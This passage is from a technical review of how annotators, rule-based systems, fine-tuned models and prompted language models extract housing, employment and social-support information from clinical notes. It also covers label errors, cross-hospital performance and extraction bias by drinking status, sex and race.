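Negative words don't always produce negative labels. At Nantes, "no home help" becomes a positive label for housing, and "no partner" becomes "single". In another of Consoli and colleagues' cases, the human annotators took "lost family" as a sign that the patient lacked support, but the model recorded support as present, apparently because the text mentioned family.

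A denial also reflects only what the patient said. Lybarger and colleagues describe a sentence in which a patient denies using drugs but has a positive drug test. SHAC annotators record both, as separate events. They label one sentence at a time where they can, so a sentence describing a patient's smoking and a following sentence denying it get conflicting labels. This preserves the evidence, but anyone who needs a single value per patient must decide which label to believe. The same problem can arise with housing, for example if a patient denies being homeless but gives a shelter as their address.

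### Whose situation the note describes

Social histories often mention relatives, which can make it unclear whom a detail describes. In the invented line "lives with daughter, works nights as a nurse", the nurse could be the patient or the daughter. The patient's age might settle it, but an annotator who sees only the sentence has to guess. Lybarger and colleagues report that relatives' jobs also caused errors in the competition's software when teams applied it to notes from a new hospital.

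Wang and colleagues had annotators record whom each statement was about, and whether it was hypothetical or uncertain. They counted a social fact only if it was current, confirmed and about the patient. Under that rule, a social worker's warning that a patient might lose her apartment would not count as a housing problem. A hospital that wanted to prevent evictions might choose to count it.

### Vague wording

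Some phrases fit more than one value or none at all. "On disability" can refer to a health condition or to a benefit payment. Lybarger and colleagues contrast a woman who doesn't work because of her disability with a patient "On SSI disability", meaning Supplemental Security Income, a federal benefit. Of the employment values they analysed, the software extracted "on disability" worst, which they attribute partly to inconsistent human labels.

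Overlapping categories cause the same trouble. Wang and colleagues note that a patient who "recently got laid off" fits both their job loss and unemployment subcategories, so their guidelines had to cover such cases. Guevara and colleagues warn users that many of these concepts are "necessarily vague" and that the labels follow the researchers' own definitions, which may be narrower than the everyday meanings. They found social support especially hard to label because relatives and friends can help a patient in many ways.

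### Copied text

Clinicians often copy a social history from an earlier note, so a line such as "works as a driver" can stay in the notes long after the patient has stopped working. Annotators may treat the copy as current because it appears in the latest note, or suspect it is out of date. Consoli and colleagues found that both the human annotators and the model gave inconsistent labels for a patient whose social history was roughly the same at two visits. Because the histories were so similar, at least some of the inconsistency must have come from the labelling.

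Copied text can also make agreement look better than it is. If ten notes contain the same easy sentence, two annotators can agree ten times on what is only one decision. A team can avoid this by removing near-duplicates before measuring agreement. Researchers face a separate problem when they build a record for each patient and have to combine notes that contradict each other.

### Rare facts

Guevara and colleagues labelled training notes containing 29,869 sentences, of which 20, or about one in 1,500, mention a housing issue. An annotator can read for hours without seeing such a mention, and can easily miss one when it appears. The researchers note that such sparse information is the most likely to escape manual review.

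Rarity also leaves a team with few cases to base its labeling rules on. The 1,700 sections in *Improving Social Determinants of Health Documentation in French EHRs* contain 971 labels for stable housing and 22 for unstable housing. With so few examples, annotators may not see a case of someone living in a motel or a caravan until the guidelines are final. The Nantes team attributes its software's weak results on housing to inconsistent labels, limited training data and the many ways physicians describe a home.

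### Errors in published labels

Gu and colleagues found labeling mistakes in both MIMIC-III collections they combined. They were using OpenAI's GPT-4o to extract social facts and revising its instructions for attributes on which it scored badly. For each of these attributes, they compared the notes with the words the model had given as evidence. When the model was right and the published label was wrong, three data scientists reviewed the note and agreed on a new label.

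| Collection | Notes | Employment | Marital status | Housing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guevara and colleagues | 200 | 14 | 23 | 0 |
| Ahsan and colleagues | 7,025 | 1 | 0 | 30 |

The Guevara set had 37 corrections, nearly one for every five notes, while the Ahsan set had 31, or one for every 227 notes. The Guevara notes are longer and had a single annotator, so that set may really contain more errors. But Gu and colleagues looked for errors where the model did badly, not in a random sample of either set, so the counts are a minimum and can't serve as error rates.

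Only 63 of the 7,025 notes originally had the label for homelessness. If most of the 30 housing corrections added or removed that label, they changed a large part of the homeless group and would change any audit that compared it with other patients.

Guevara and colleagues also found that human error was among the main reasons their models' output differed from the reference labels. Consoli and colleagues and the Nantes team both list human error as a separate type of error. Some of the extractor mistakes counted in published scores are therefore mistakes in the labels.

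### Using language models to label notes

Consoli and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to label social histories for social support, employment and tobacco use. For 2,048 histories, they estimate that the model was about 13 times faster and 19 times cheaper than human annotators. The job took 8.5 minutes and cost less than two dollars per category. The researchers still needed human labels on 100 notes, which they compared with the model's answers to choose the two examples in its instructions.

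A simple classifier trained on the model's labels did almost as well as one trained on human labels. The average difference in AUROC was 0.019, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect.

With the best instructions for each category, kappa between the model and the human labels was 0.87 for social support, 0.82 for employment and 0.92 for tobacco. But Consoli and colleagues had balanced the test notes so that half were positive, which makes a high kappa easier to reach. If a model matches the human label on 95% of positive notes and 95% of negative ones, kappa is 0.90 in a balanced sample. In a sample of 1,000 notes with only 20 positives, the same model would find 19 of the 20 but wrongly mark 49 others, and kappa would fall to 0.41. The researchers didn't test housing, where a hospital's notes would look much more like the second sample.

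Artificial text also needs human checks. *Synth-SBDH* describes its collection as far cheaper than real notes labelled by experts, but its human evaluation found 71% alignment between people and the language model.

A model can help human annotators by suggesting labels for them to accept or correct, or by labelling the notes separately so that people review only its disagreements with the human labels. Suggestions save more time, but a tired annotator may accept a plausible wrong answer. Labelling separately avoids that influence, and a similar method was used to find the errors in the MIMIC-III sets.

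Neither method reliably catches an error that the person and the model share. Imagine 1,000 notes with a yes-or-no label for unstable housing. The human labels are wrong on 40 notes. The model makes the same mistake on 15 of these and gets the other 25 right, but it is wrong on another 50 notes that the person labelled correctly. Reviewers check the 75 disagreements and settle every one correctly:

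| | Before review | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the human labels | 40 | 15 |
| Model's measured accuracy | 92.5% | 95.0% |
| Model's true accuracy | 93.5% | 93.5% |

The labels have improved, but the 15 shared errors remain, and the model now looks better than it is. Reviewing only the disagreements can correct human errors that lowered the model's score, but it always misses errors that the model shares, which are counted as correct answers. GPT-4o's score on labels corrected with its own help may be inflated for this reason.

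A person and a model are likely to make the same error when a phrase has a plausible but wrong reading. For example, both may label "lives with family" as stable housing, even when the patient lost an apartment last week. A second model can reveal such an error only if it labels the phrase differently.

A more reliable check is to have a second person relabel a random sample of the notes on which the first person and the model agree, without seeing either answer. The sample has to be fairly large. In the example, 15 of the 925 agreed notes are wrong, and a random sample of 100 would miss all 15 nearly one time in five. The second person also needs information the first lacked, such as the rest of the patient's record or a social worker's knowledge of local shelters, or they may repeat the same mistake.

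## How software extracts the attributes

People can label a few thousand notes by hand, but a large hospital has millions, so an auditor needs software that reads each note and fills in the fields. Developers build such extractors mainly by writing rules, training a model on hand-labelled notes, or giving a general-purpose LLM written instructions. Some recent systems combine rules with an LLM.

### Rules and word lists

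The simplest rule-based extractor is a list of phrases, like the one Hatef and colleagues used to search for "homeless". More elaborate rules can work out facts that a note only implies. Conway, Keyhani and colleagues (2019), in *Moonstone*, describe a program of that name for the notes of American veterans. It looks for where the patient lives, whether the patient lives alone, and whether anyone helps. It works through a note in five steps:

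1. It splits the text into sections, sentences and words.
2. It replaces everyday words with general symbols, so that "husband", "wife" and "significant other" all become SPOUSE.
3. It looks for combinations of symbols. If a friend or relative, a phrase about giving care and a word for the patient appear close together, it records possible support.
4. It checks for negation, so "he receives no help from his family" doesn't count as support.
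5. It applies rules about what a sentence implies. From "Grandson currently living with the patient in his apartment", it concludes that the patient doesn't live alone.

The combinations can match words in any order, so a small set of rules can handle sentences full of unfamiliar words. Ignoring word order also causes some errors. Conway and colleagues point out that a sentence about a wife helping the patient take medicine can use the same words as one about the patient helping the wife, but only the first describes support for the patient.

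Conway and colleagues tested Moonstone on the notes of veterans aged 65 or older with heart failure, a heart attack, pneumonia or a stroke. Precision was 0.98 for living at home but 0.66 for being homeless or marginally housed, so about a third of the homeless or marginal labels were wrong. These figures may be too high. An early version of Moonstone marked the passages that the annotators reviewed, and a final annotator looked only at cases where the program and the annotators disagreed, so nobody rechecked the errors that both made.

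Rule-based software can find only wording that someone thought to include. Wang and colleagues built a word list from earlier studies and patient questionnaires, then added synonyms from a medical vocabulary and phrases that another program rated as similar in meaning. The system had an average precision of 0.96 but a recall of only 0.68 across seven broad domains, such as housing and employment. It did worse on the 23 narrower subcategories, where it found 159 of 322 labels and added 79 wrong ones. It missed "patient owns multiple homes" as evidence of secure housing and didn't recognise "Section 8", a government rent subsidy. It also mistook eating problems caused by gut disease for a shortage of food.

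ENACT, a network of American research hospitals, narrowed the task because it decided that a general-purpose extractor was unrealistic. *Development and validation of natural language processing algorithms* (Wang, Hilsman and colleagues, 2025) describes the network's housing algorithm, which reads only emergency department notes for patients with an opioid or stimulant use disorder. It looks for homelessness and for unstable, temporary, emergency and recovery housing. Teams in Kentucky and Pittsburgh developed it, with Rochester and Houston as test sites. The network doesn't expect it to work on other patients or other kinds of notes.

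Rules that closely follow the label scheme can still beat a language model. *Extracting Social Support and Social Isolation Information From Clinical Psychiatry Notes* (Patra, Lepow and colleagues, 2025) compared a rule-based system with Flan-T5, an open language model from Google. The rules had an average F1 of 0.89 at Mount Sinai and 0.85 at Weill Cornell, compared with 0.65 and 0.82 for Flan-T5. Wang and colleagues argue that the rules did well because they closely mirrored the annotators' rule book. If so, the advantage might disappear under a different label scheme.

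### Models trained on labelled notes

Developers can also let a model learn the wording from examples, which researchers call fine-tuning. They start with a language model already trained on general text and have it label a sentence that a person has also labelled. They compare the model's label with the human one and adjust the model's internal numbers to make the human label more likely. After many repetitions, the model can label sentences it hasn't seen.

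Fine-tuned models dominated the 2022 n2c2/UW competition, in which teams extracted SHAC events from social history sections. Most of the top teams used versions of BERT, an earlier Google language model. Dogan and colleagues list F1 scores of 0.889 for Microsoft's team and 0.881 for the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. These scores pool work and living status with alcohol, drugs and tobacco, so they don't show how well the systems recognised homelessness.

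Guevara and colleagues worked with whole notes, using 60% of their cancer notes for training, 20% for development and 20% for testing. Because 97% of the training sentences had no social label, the researchers left some of these out to keep them from dominating the training. They trained BERT and four sizes of Flan-T5. Flan-T5 outputs its label as text, so a small program converted near misses such as "RELAT" into "RELATIONSHIP".

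Because so few training sentences mentioned housing, transport or children, the researchers had GPT-3.5 write more. It wrote one batch from examples in the annotation guidelines and another from that first batch, to vary the wording. The 1,800 artificial sentences helped most where real ones were scarce. One mid-sized Flan-T5 model's F1 score on housing rose from 0 to 0.67, although BERT's average score fell. With the artificial sentences, the researchers could remove about half of the human-labelled training data before performance dropped, compared with 10% to 20% without them.

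The best models reached a macro-F1 of about 0.70 on both tasks, finding social facts of any kind and finding only adverse ones. The paper's abstract and results section differ on which of the two largest models did better at each task. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each category, so a category with four test sentences counts as much as one with 158. The table gives results for the largest model, trained with the artificial sentences, on the cancer notes and on the MIMIC-III notes from another hospital.

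| Category | Cancer test sentences | F1 | MIMIC-III sentences | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship | 158 | 0.93 | 180 | 0.91 |
| Employment | 64 | 0.80 | 70 | 0.69 |
| Social support | 61 | 0.60 | 122 | 0.33 |
| Young child | 22 | 0.47 | 27 | 0.44 |
| Transportation | 6 | 0.47 | 3 | 0.24 |
| Housing | 4 | 0.67 | 3 | 0.24 |
| No social fact | 10,582 | 1.00 | 4,968 | 0.98 |

The macro-F1 includes the easy last row. Averaging only the six social categories gives 0.66 on the cancer notes and 0.48 on MIMIC-III.

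### What 93.8% against 2.0% means

Guevara and colleagues also counted patients instead of sentences. Annotators found at least one adverse social determinant in the notes of 48 patients. The models identified 45 of these patients (reported in the abstract as 93.8%), while diagnosis codes identified one (2.0%). For social determinants of any kind, the models identified 89 of 93 patients.

The 93.8% figure covers only patients whose clinicians wrote about their problems, so it doesn't measure the share of all patients in difficulty that the software would find. It measures recall, so it also doesn't count patients whom the models wrongly marked. With only 48 patients, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 83% and 98%.

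Detecting that a patient has some adverse circumstance is easier than identifying which one. When the researchers scored each category separately at patient level, the macro-F1 for adverse circumstances was 0.71 for the models and 0.17 for the codes. These category scores are the relevant ones for an auditor who needs to know, for example, which patients are unemployed.

The paper also compared its fine-tuned models with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The fine-tuned models scored higher than GPT-4 on social facts of any kind (0.92 to 0.88) but lower on adverse ones (0.86 to 0.90). Because privacy rules prevented the use of real notes with the GPT models, the test used 480 sentences written by GPT-3.5, all containing a social fact. It therefore couldn't measure how often either method finds social facts that aren't there in ordinary clinical text.

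### Newer uses of artificial text

Other teams have since used more artificial training text. In *On the development and validation of large language model-based classifiers*, Gabriel, Litake and colleagues (2024) used GPT models to insert social facts into training data, then tested the resulting extractors on MIMIC-III and their own hospital's records.

*SynthEHR-Eviction* (2025) applies the idea to eviction, which appears in notes but rarely in codes. On human-checked data, open models fine-tuned on its artificial notes reached a macro-F1 of 88.8% for eviction and 90.3% for other social determinants. GPT-4o, the best prompted model, came close with an automatically tuned prompt, at 87.8% and 87.3%. The smaller GPT-4o-mini scored much lower, at 69.1% and 78.1%.

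### Prompted language models

An LLM can extract attributes without any training on labelled notes. The developer writes a prompt that describes the attribute, the permitted values and the form of the answer. A short prompt for housing might read:

```
Read the clinical note and report the patient's current housing.

Choose one value:
- stable: the patient has a settled home
- unstable: the patient is homeless, in a shelter or
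  staying somewhere temporarily
- unknown: the note does not give current housing

Ignore past housing, other people's housing and
unanswered template questions.

Copy the supporting words exactly as they appear in the
note. If the value is unknown, leave the quotation empty.

Return only this, with the blanks filled in:
{"housing": "", "quotation": ""}
```

Suppose the note reads "Lost apt in May, on brother's couch since. Brother works nights." The model should return:

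```
{"housing": "unstable",
 "quotation": "Lost apt in May, on brother's couch since"}
```

Before storing the answer, a program checks that "unstable" is a permitted value and searches the note for the quotation. If the quotation isn't there, the program can prompt the model again or pass the note to a person. If it is, the program fills in the housing field and saves the quotation and the note's date with the value.

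The search catches invented evidence but not misreadings. If another note said that the brother had lost his apartment and moved in with the patient, the model could quote the line exactly and still label the patient as unstably housed. The model also can't support a value of "unknown" with a quotation, since there is nothing to quote. But the quotations let a reviewer check most values without rereading the whole note.

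### Prompting with guidelines and examples

Dogan and colleagues used a more demanding version of this design on SHAC. They gave the model the full annotation guidelines and 50 labelled examples, and asked it for each event's values, supporting words and character positions. They ran the model on each note three times and kept the majority answers. A program then corrected wrong character positions and removed events that lacked a required value.

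With OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model that works through intermediate steps before it answers, the method scored an F1 of 0.866. That would have placed it between the second and third of the four 2022 teams in the comparison. It scored 0.88 for living status and 0.84 for employment. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored higher on both, with 0.91 and 0.86, but lower overall because it did worse on alcohol, drugs and tobacco. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.591 and sometimes copied facts from the examples instead of the patient's note.

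For comparison, Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4 scored 0.65 on SHAC events in 2023 with one example in its prompt. Some of the progress since then comes from better prompts. In trials on 30 notes, o4-mini's score rose from 0.786 with no examples to 0.881 with 50, then fell to 0.756 with 100. Replacing the full guidelines with an LLM-written summary also lowered the score. But the 30 notes came from the test set, so choosing settings based on them may have slightly inflated the final result.

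The examples also need checking. One example in the paper describes a patient who "lives alone" but gives the value as "with others". A model that learned from it could repeat the mistake.

Dogan and colleagues reviewed the output for 100 records and found 78 places where the scoring had penalised the model. They attributed 23 of these to the reference labels or the scoring, and the other 55 to real errors by the model. In 21 of those 55, the model reported only one event when the note described several of the same type, so it could leave out a former home or a current shelter. The model also tended to miss homelessness when the note used a phrase such as "on the streets".

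### Adjusting how much evidence a model needs

A developer can make a prompted model more or less cautious by changing its instructions. Wang and colleagues wrote three versions of their prompt. The strict one accepted only explicit evidence, the balanced one also accepted strong implications, and the liberal one accepted anything reasonably likely. The strict prompt gave the best precision and the liberal prompt the best recall.

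Difficult examples in the prompt also improved precision on the subcategories, which was 0.90 with explanations of cases that the human annotators had needed to discuss, compared with 0.86 with easy examples. The model still sometimes ignored definitions in the prompt or treated a past situation as current.

The best GPT models had a macro-F1 of 0.89 on the seven broad domains and 0.88 on the subcategories. The researchers then combined o4-mini with their rules. They ran the model with each of the three prompts and counted a domain if at least two answers included it or the rules found it. This raised the domain score to 0.92, though the margins of error overlap. The rules alone supplied 32 of the 402 labels, including "involved in church community" as a sign of social contact, which the model had missed. The researchers didn't use the rules for subcategories because the rules performed poorly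 there.

With examples in the prompt, the measured cost per passage was $0.008 for o4-mini and $0.029 for GPT-5. At those prices, 100,000 passages would cost about $800 with o4-mini or $2,900 with GPT-5. Sending the passages to o4-mini one at a time would take about ten days.

### Reading a whole hospital stay

Khan, Landes and colleagues (2026), in *Social Determinants of Health Prediction for ICD-9 Code with Reasoning Models*, prompted models to assign eight social codes from the older ICD-9 system, including homelessness and unemployment, using all the notes from 139 MIMIC-III admissions. The models read one note at a time, and a program pooled their answers for each admission. Because the hospital's coders had missed many social problems, an annotator first added missing codes that the notes supported.

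The prompt contained many of the instructions a rule-based system would need. The model could assign the unemployment code only if the note contained a listed phrase, such as "laid off" or "out of work". It had to ignore "work of breathing" and "social work". It could never give a homeless patient the code for being unable to afford basic needs, even if the note mentioned both problems. If a code was in doubt, the model had to leave it out. It returned only the codes, with no quotations, so a reviewer would have to search the notes for the evidence.

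GPT-5-mini did best, with exactly the right set of codes for 72% of admissions and an F1 of 0.89 with all codes pooled. The same output scored only 0.67 against the hospital's original codes, because the model often found problems that the coders had left out.

Two open reasoning models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-32B, scored 0.85 and 0.84. Hospitals can run these models on their own computers, which keeps patient notes in house. Khan and colleagues attribute much of the difference between models to reasoning, since GPT-3.5 and Llama-3.3-70B, which aren't reasoning models, scored 0.41 and 0.70. But GPT-4o-mini isn't a reasoning model either, and it scored 0.86, so a model's age and quality may matter as much.

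### Why scores from different papers can't be ranked

| Study | What the software read | Measure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guevara and colleagues | Sentences from whole notes | macro-F1 | 0.70 |
| *SynthEHR-Eviction* | Clinical notes, eviction status | macro-F1 | 0.89 |
| Dogan and colleagues | Social history sections | micro-F1 | 0.87 |
| Wang and colleagues | Passages from a keyword search | macro-F1 | 0.92 |
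| Khan and colleagues | All notes from an admission | micro-F1 | 0.89 |

Each team in this table set its software a different task, so the scores don't show that Wang and colleagues have the best extractor. Dogan and colleagues asked for detailed events with supporting words, while Wang and colleagues' 0.92 is for recognising that a short passage concerns a broad subject such as housing. The rules for counting a match also differ. Dogan and colleagues accepted any overlap between the model's phrase and the annotator's.

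The averages also differ. Micro-F1 pools the answers from every category into a single score, so common categories dominate. In Khan and colleagues' data, homelessness accounts for 97 of 207 codes, and the model was very good at identifying it. The paper reports a micro-F1 of 0.89 but a macro-F1 of 0.67 for the same output. The eight published code scores average 0.75, and the reported 0.67 fits an average that includes a ninth category with a score of zero. In Guevara and colleagues' paper, an extra category raised the average.

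Some studies don't report F1. *A large language model-based approach to quantifying the effects of social determinants* extracted 23 factors from the psychosocial assessments of patients being considered for a liver transplant. Its average accuracy was 0.859 on a random sample of 101 cases. Like raw agreement, accuracy can be high for a rare problem even if the program never finds it.

How a team selects its text can matter more than the model. Wang and colleagues used their rules to find the test passages, so almost all of them contained a social fact in wording the rules recognised. This may have exaggerated how much the rules added to the combined system. The researchers also tested the model on 500 unfiltered passages and found few false positives, but only 42 of those passages contained a social fact, too few to estimate recall reliably.

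A keyword search also limits what the model can find. Suppose the search picks up 70% of the passages about housing and the model correctly labels 90% of those. The whole system finds only 63%, although a test on the selected passages alone would show a recall of 90%.

Two extractors' scores are more comparable when both are tested on the same notes with the same labels and scoring rules. An auditor choosing between two products would learn more from running both on 200 local notes than from comparing their published scores.

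### Why rare values score worst

A trained model has few chances to learn a rare value. Twenty sentences about housing might include "shelter" and "eviction" but not "sleeping in his car". Artificial sentences can fill some of the gaps, but only if they contain the odd phrases clinicians use.

Rare values also have few test cases, so their scores are unstable. Guevara and colleagues' cancer test set has four housing sentences. A model with no false positives would have an F1 of 0.67 if it found two of the four and 0.86 if it found three.

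False alarms add to the problem. In the team's training notes, 29,849 sentences don't mention a housing issue. A model that wrongly flagged 0.5% of them as mentioning one would produce about 149 false alarms, compared with 20 true cases.

Prompted models don't depend on a supply of training examples, but Khan and colleagues' results still varied widely from code to code:

| Problem | Admissions | Precision | Recall |
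|---|---|---|---|
| Homelessness | 97 | 100% | 95% |
| Family alcoholism | 30 | 97% | 100% |
| Unemployment | 28 | 96% | 85% |
| Legal problems | 14 | 56% | 45% |
| Physical or sexual abuse | 14 | 72% | 74% |
| No family caregiver | 12 | 96% | 53% |
| Unable to afford basic needs | 8 | 100% | 71% |
| Emotional abuse | 4 | 100% | 25% |

Rarity is only part of the explanation, since the model did better on unaffordable basic needs, with eight cases, than on legal problems, with 14. Khan and colleagues point to wording. Clinicians tend to write "homeless" or "father alcoholic" explicitly, while evidence that a patient has no caregiver may be scattered across several notes. The instruction to leave out doubtful codes probably also lowered recall.

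The software identified homelessness well partly because it was common in this sample. The researchers chose many admissions for their existing social codes, and 70% of the sample involved a homeless patient. Precision could be lower on an ordinary ward, where fewer patients are homeless.

### Moving to another hospital

Guevara and colleagues' best model for social facts of any kind scored about the same on patients from another cancer programme in the same hospital system (macro-F1 0.71), but its score fell to 0.55 on MIMIC-III notes. The model still identified relationship status, probably because "married" and "divorced" are standard words everywhere, but its F1 for social support fell from 0.60 to 0.33. Some of the drop in its employment score may come from errors in the reference labels, since Gu and colleagues later corrected the employment label on 14 of the 200 MIMIC-III notes.

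The performance of newer models can also vary widely between hospitals. Keloth and colleagues (2025), cited by Wang and colleagues, fine-tuned Llama models and tested them at four institutions. Macro-F1 ranged from 0.53 to 0.84 for broad categories and from 0.45 to 0.59 for finer ones, though some of the finer categories also required the model to tell past from present.

Wang, Hilsman and colleagues describe why the move is hard. Nine of the 13 participating ENACT hospitals use record software from the same company, Epic, but their notes differ in templates, formatting and storage. One hospital's data warehouse removed tables and line breaks. Another converted notes to PDF files, and at Pittsburgh the system duplicated notes after a doctor signed them. These problems added three to four weeks to the work.

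Losing a note's formatting can change its apparent meaning. For example, a table might have the headings "Homeless", "Unemployed" and "Lives alone" and the answers "No", "No" and "Yes". Without its layout, it becomes "Homeless Unemployed Lives alone No No Yes". A keyword rule would probably find three problems, and even a careful reader might be unsure which answer belongs to which heading.

Across all of ENACT's extraction tasks, which also include sleep problems and delirium, F1 ranged from 0.53 to 0.96 between sites. The kind of error can also vary. The network's sleep algorithm had high recall and low precision at Pittsburgh, but low recall and high precision in Florida and Houston. A housing extractor that behaved the same way would overcount homeless patients at one hospital and undercount them at another. Each hospital therefore needs to test the software on its own labelled sample.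 ENACT estimates that running the software takes at least half of one technical employee's time.

Software can also make more mistakes for some patient groups than others within a single hospital, and the hospital's average score would hide the difference.

### Moving from social histories to whole notes

A social history section in SHAC averages about 38 words, nearly all of them about how the patient lives. Guevara and colleagues' training notes average 62 sentences, only two of which contain a social fact. An extractor built for social histories can treat "works" as referring to a job and "alone" as referring to living alone. Elsewhere in a note, the same words can describe a medicine that works, a patient's work of breathing, or a patient who walks to the bathroom alone.

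Reading only social histories avoids much of this confusion but misses facts recorded elsewhere. For example, a doctor might mention an eviction only when explaining why a patient stopped taking insulin.

The amount of text the software reads at once also affects what it can extract. Guevara and colleagues' models read only one sentence at a time. Wang and colleagues included 150 characters on each side of a keyword, which is usually enough to show whose job or home the passage describes, but not if it describes the patient's daughter and she was introduced a page earlier. An LLM can read the entire note, at greater cost. But Khan and colleagues' models read each note separately, so they couldn't use a social worker's note from Monday to interpret "back to the Mission" in Friday's discharge summary.

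## Extraction errors that differ between groups of patients

An extractor's average score mostly reflects how well it does on the largest group of patients. Suppose a hospital tests its housing extractor on 100 patients whose notes describe unstable housing. Eighty speak English with their doctors and 20 need an interpreter. The extractor finds 72 of the 80 (90%) but only 10 of the 20 (50%). Its overall recall is 82%, which looks good even though the extractor misses half of the patients who need an interpreter.

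An auditor uses the extractor's output to assign each patient to a group. With this extractor, the auditor would put ten of the interpreter patients in the wrong group. Such errors can create a false gap between groups or hide a real one.

Extraction errors may differ between groups for several reasons. Clinicians may describe the same problem differently in different patients. The training notes may come mainly from one group. In the cancer notes that Guevara and colleagues used, for example, 396 of the 462 training patients were white, 24 were Black and eight were Hispanic. A language model may also have learned from general text to associate certain facts, such as drinking and drug use.

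### Drug use that the notes don't report

In *Spurious Correlations and Beyond*, Sakib, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models infer drug use from drinking or smoking. They used the MIMIC-III part of SHAC, which has labels for all three. The model first copied out any words about drug use, then answered a multiple-choice question about whether the use was current, past or absent. If a note says that a patient drinks occasionally and denies using drugs, the right answer is "absent".

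The researchers took the notes in which annotators had found no drug use, or no information about it, and counted how often Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, reported current or past use. It did so in 66.2% of the notes that documented drinking and 28.8% of those that didn't. For smoking, the rates were 61.1% and 29.8%. The percentages imply that the model wrongly reported drug use in about 96 of 145 notes with drinking and 64 of 222 without.

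To check whether the words themselves were responsible, the researchers deleted the mentions of alcohol and ran the model again. The false positive rate in the drinkers' notes fell from 66.2% to 55.2%. Deleting the mentions of smoking instead lowered it only to 64.1%. The mentions of alcohol therefore contribute to the false reports of drug use, but they explain only part of the gap, because the rate without them was still more than double the 25.2% in the other notes. Something else in the drinkers' notes must also cause false positives, perhaps the way clinicians write about these patients.

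### What reduced the false positives

Sakib and colleagues then tried several remedies. They gave the model worked examples, warned it not to assume that one habit implies another, or told it to pick out the relevant facts and explain its reasoning before answering. They also fine-tuned a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, on the MIMIC-III part of SHAC.

| Model and method | False positives, drinking documented | False positives, no drinking documented | Gap (points) |
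|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, instructions only | 66.2% | 28.8% | 37 |
| With three examples | 48.3% | 11.7% | 37 |
| With up to eight examples | 45.5% | 10.8% | 35 |
| With warnings | 40.7% | 5.4% | 35 |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 33.8% | 6.8% | 27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B before fine-tuning | 73.1% | 37.4% | 36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B after fine-tuning | 32.4% | 12.2% | 20 |

Giving the model three examples lowered both rates by 17 or 18 points, so the gap between drinkers and other patients hardly changed. A developer who checked only the average rate would have seen a large improvement and missed the remaining gap. Step-by-step reasoning and fine-tuning narrowed it, but the model still wrongly reported drug use in about a third of the drinkers' notes.

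The remedies worked better on some models than on others. Warnings barely helped Llama3-Med42-70B, a version of Llama adapted for medicine, whose false-positive rate in drinkers' notes fell from 66.9% to 62.8%. With three examples, Qwen-72B, an open model from Alibaba, had a smaller gap between drinkers' notes and other notes (62.8% against 46.9%), but only because it also invented drug use in nearly half of the other notes. The paper reports only false positives, so it doesn't show whether the more cautious prompts also made the models miss real drug use.

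These results are about substance use and may not apply to housing or work. Clinicians often list alcohol, tobacco and drugs side by side, which may make them unusually easy to confuse. A model might similarly treat drug use as a sign of homelessness, but Sakib and colleagues didn't test for that.

### Men and women

In the same study, the researchers linked the notes to each patient's recorded sex. When a note documented drinking but no drug use, Llama-3.1-70B without examples wrongly reported drug use for 71.2% of men and 53.7% of women. When a note did not document drinking, the rates were almost the same, at 28.4% and 29.1%. The gap among drinkers remained after the researchers added three examples (52.9% of men against 36.6% of women), and it was similar for the fine-tuned smaller model (36.5% against 22.0%).

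The paper describes this pattern as persisting across models, but Qwen-72B did worse on women who drank (68.3%) than on men (60.6%). The percentages also imply small groups, with 104 notes about men and 41 about women, so a gap of 17 points is only just larger than chance would usually produce. The figures for patients who both smoked and drank are harder to use, because when Llama-3.1-70B was given no examples, its rates for men and for women were both higher than the published combined rate.

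The comparison also does not show that the models were reacting to the patient's sex. Men's notes may differ from women's in other ways, for example by describing past drug use more ambiguously. To separate these explanations, a researcher has to change the patient's sex in the text and nothing else.

### Adding race and gender to a sentence

Guevara and colleagues had GPT-4 add a race or ethnicity and a gender to artificial sentences about social circumstances, so that a "widower" might become a "Hispanic widower". After checking the results by hand, they had 419 sentences that mentioned a social fact, of which 253 mentioned an adverse one. They then compared each model's labels for the original and altered versions. The added words don't change whether a person has a job or a home, so a reliable extractor should give both versions the same label.

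| Task | Labels changed, fine-tuned Flan-T5 | Labels changed, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Any social fact | 14.3% | 21.5% |
| Adverse social facts only | 9.9% | 18.2% |

The fine-tuned models were more stable on both tasks, and the differences were statistically significant. They still changed their label for about one sentence in seven on the first task. ChatGPT was least stable on social support, where it changed its label for 27 of 48 sentences.

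A model that often changes its labels when descriptors are added is unstable, but it is biased between groups only if some descriptors change its labels more often than others. On the first task, ChatGPT changed its label more often when the added gender was female than when it was male, the only significant difference the study found between descriptors. Hispanic descriptors caused the most changes on the first task and Black descriptors on the second, for both kinds of model, but these differences could have been due to chance.

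The test has other limits. GPT-4 sometimes reworded a sentence slightly when it added the descriptor, and the test didn't include a neutral addition such as "tall" for comparison, so the new wording may have changed some labels. The published rates also don't show whether a change made a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right. Because every sentence contained a social fact, the test couldn't measure false alarms, a limit it shares with the team's accuracy test of the GPT models.

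### Scores by race and sex in Florida

Another approach is to score an extractor separately on each group's real notes. Yu, Peng and colleagues did this in *Identifying Social Determinants of Health from Clinical Narratives* (2024) for SODA, an extractor they built for the University of Florida's hospitals. They did so partly because an earlier program for detecting opioid misuse had missed 32% of cases among Black patients and 17% among white patients.

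SODA covers 19 categories, including employment, marital status, living conditions, finances, smoking and alcohol. The researchers tested it on cancer patients' notes and counted an item as correct only if SODA marked exactly the same words as the annotators.

| Group | Patients | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 92 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Black | 41 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
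| Other | 16 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Men | 37 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Women | 85 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.88 |

SODA's F1 scores for white and Black patients are close, but an auditor who looked only at F1 would overlook a difference in the kinds of errors it made. About 17% of the items it extracted for Black patients were wrong, compared with 7% for white patients, while it missed slightly fewer items in Black patients' notes. For the "other" group, which combines Asian, Native American, multiracial and other patients, SODA missed 30% of items, but that figure comes from 16 people.

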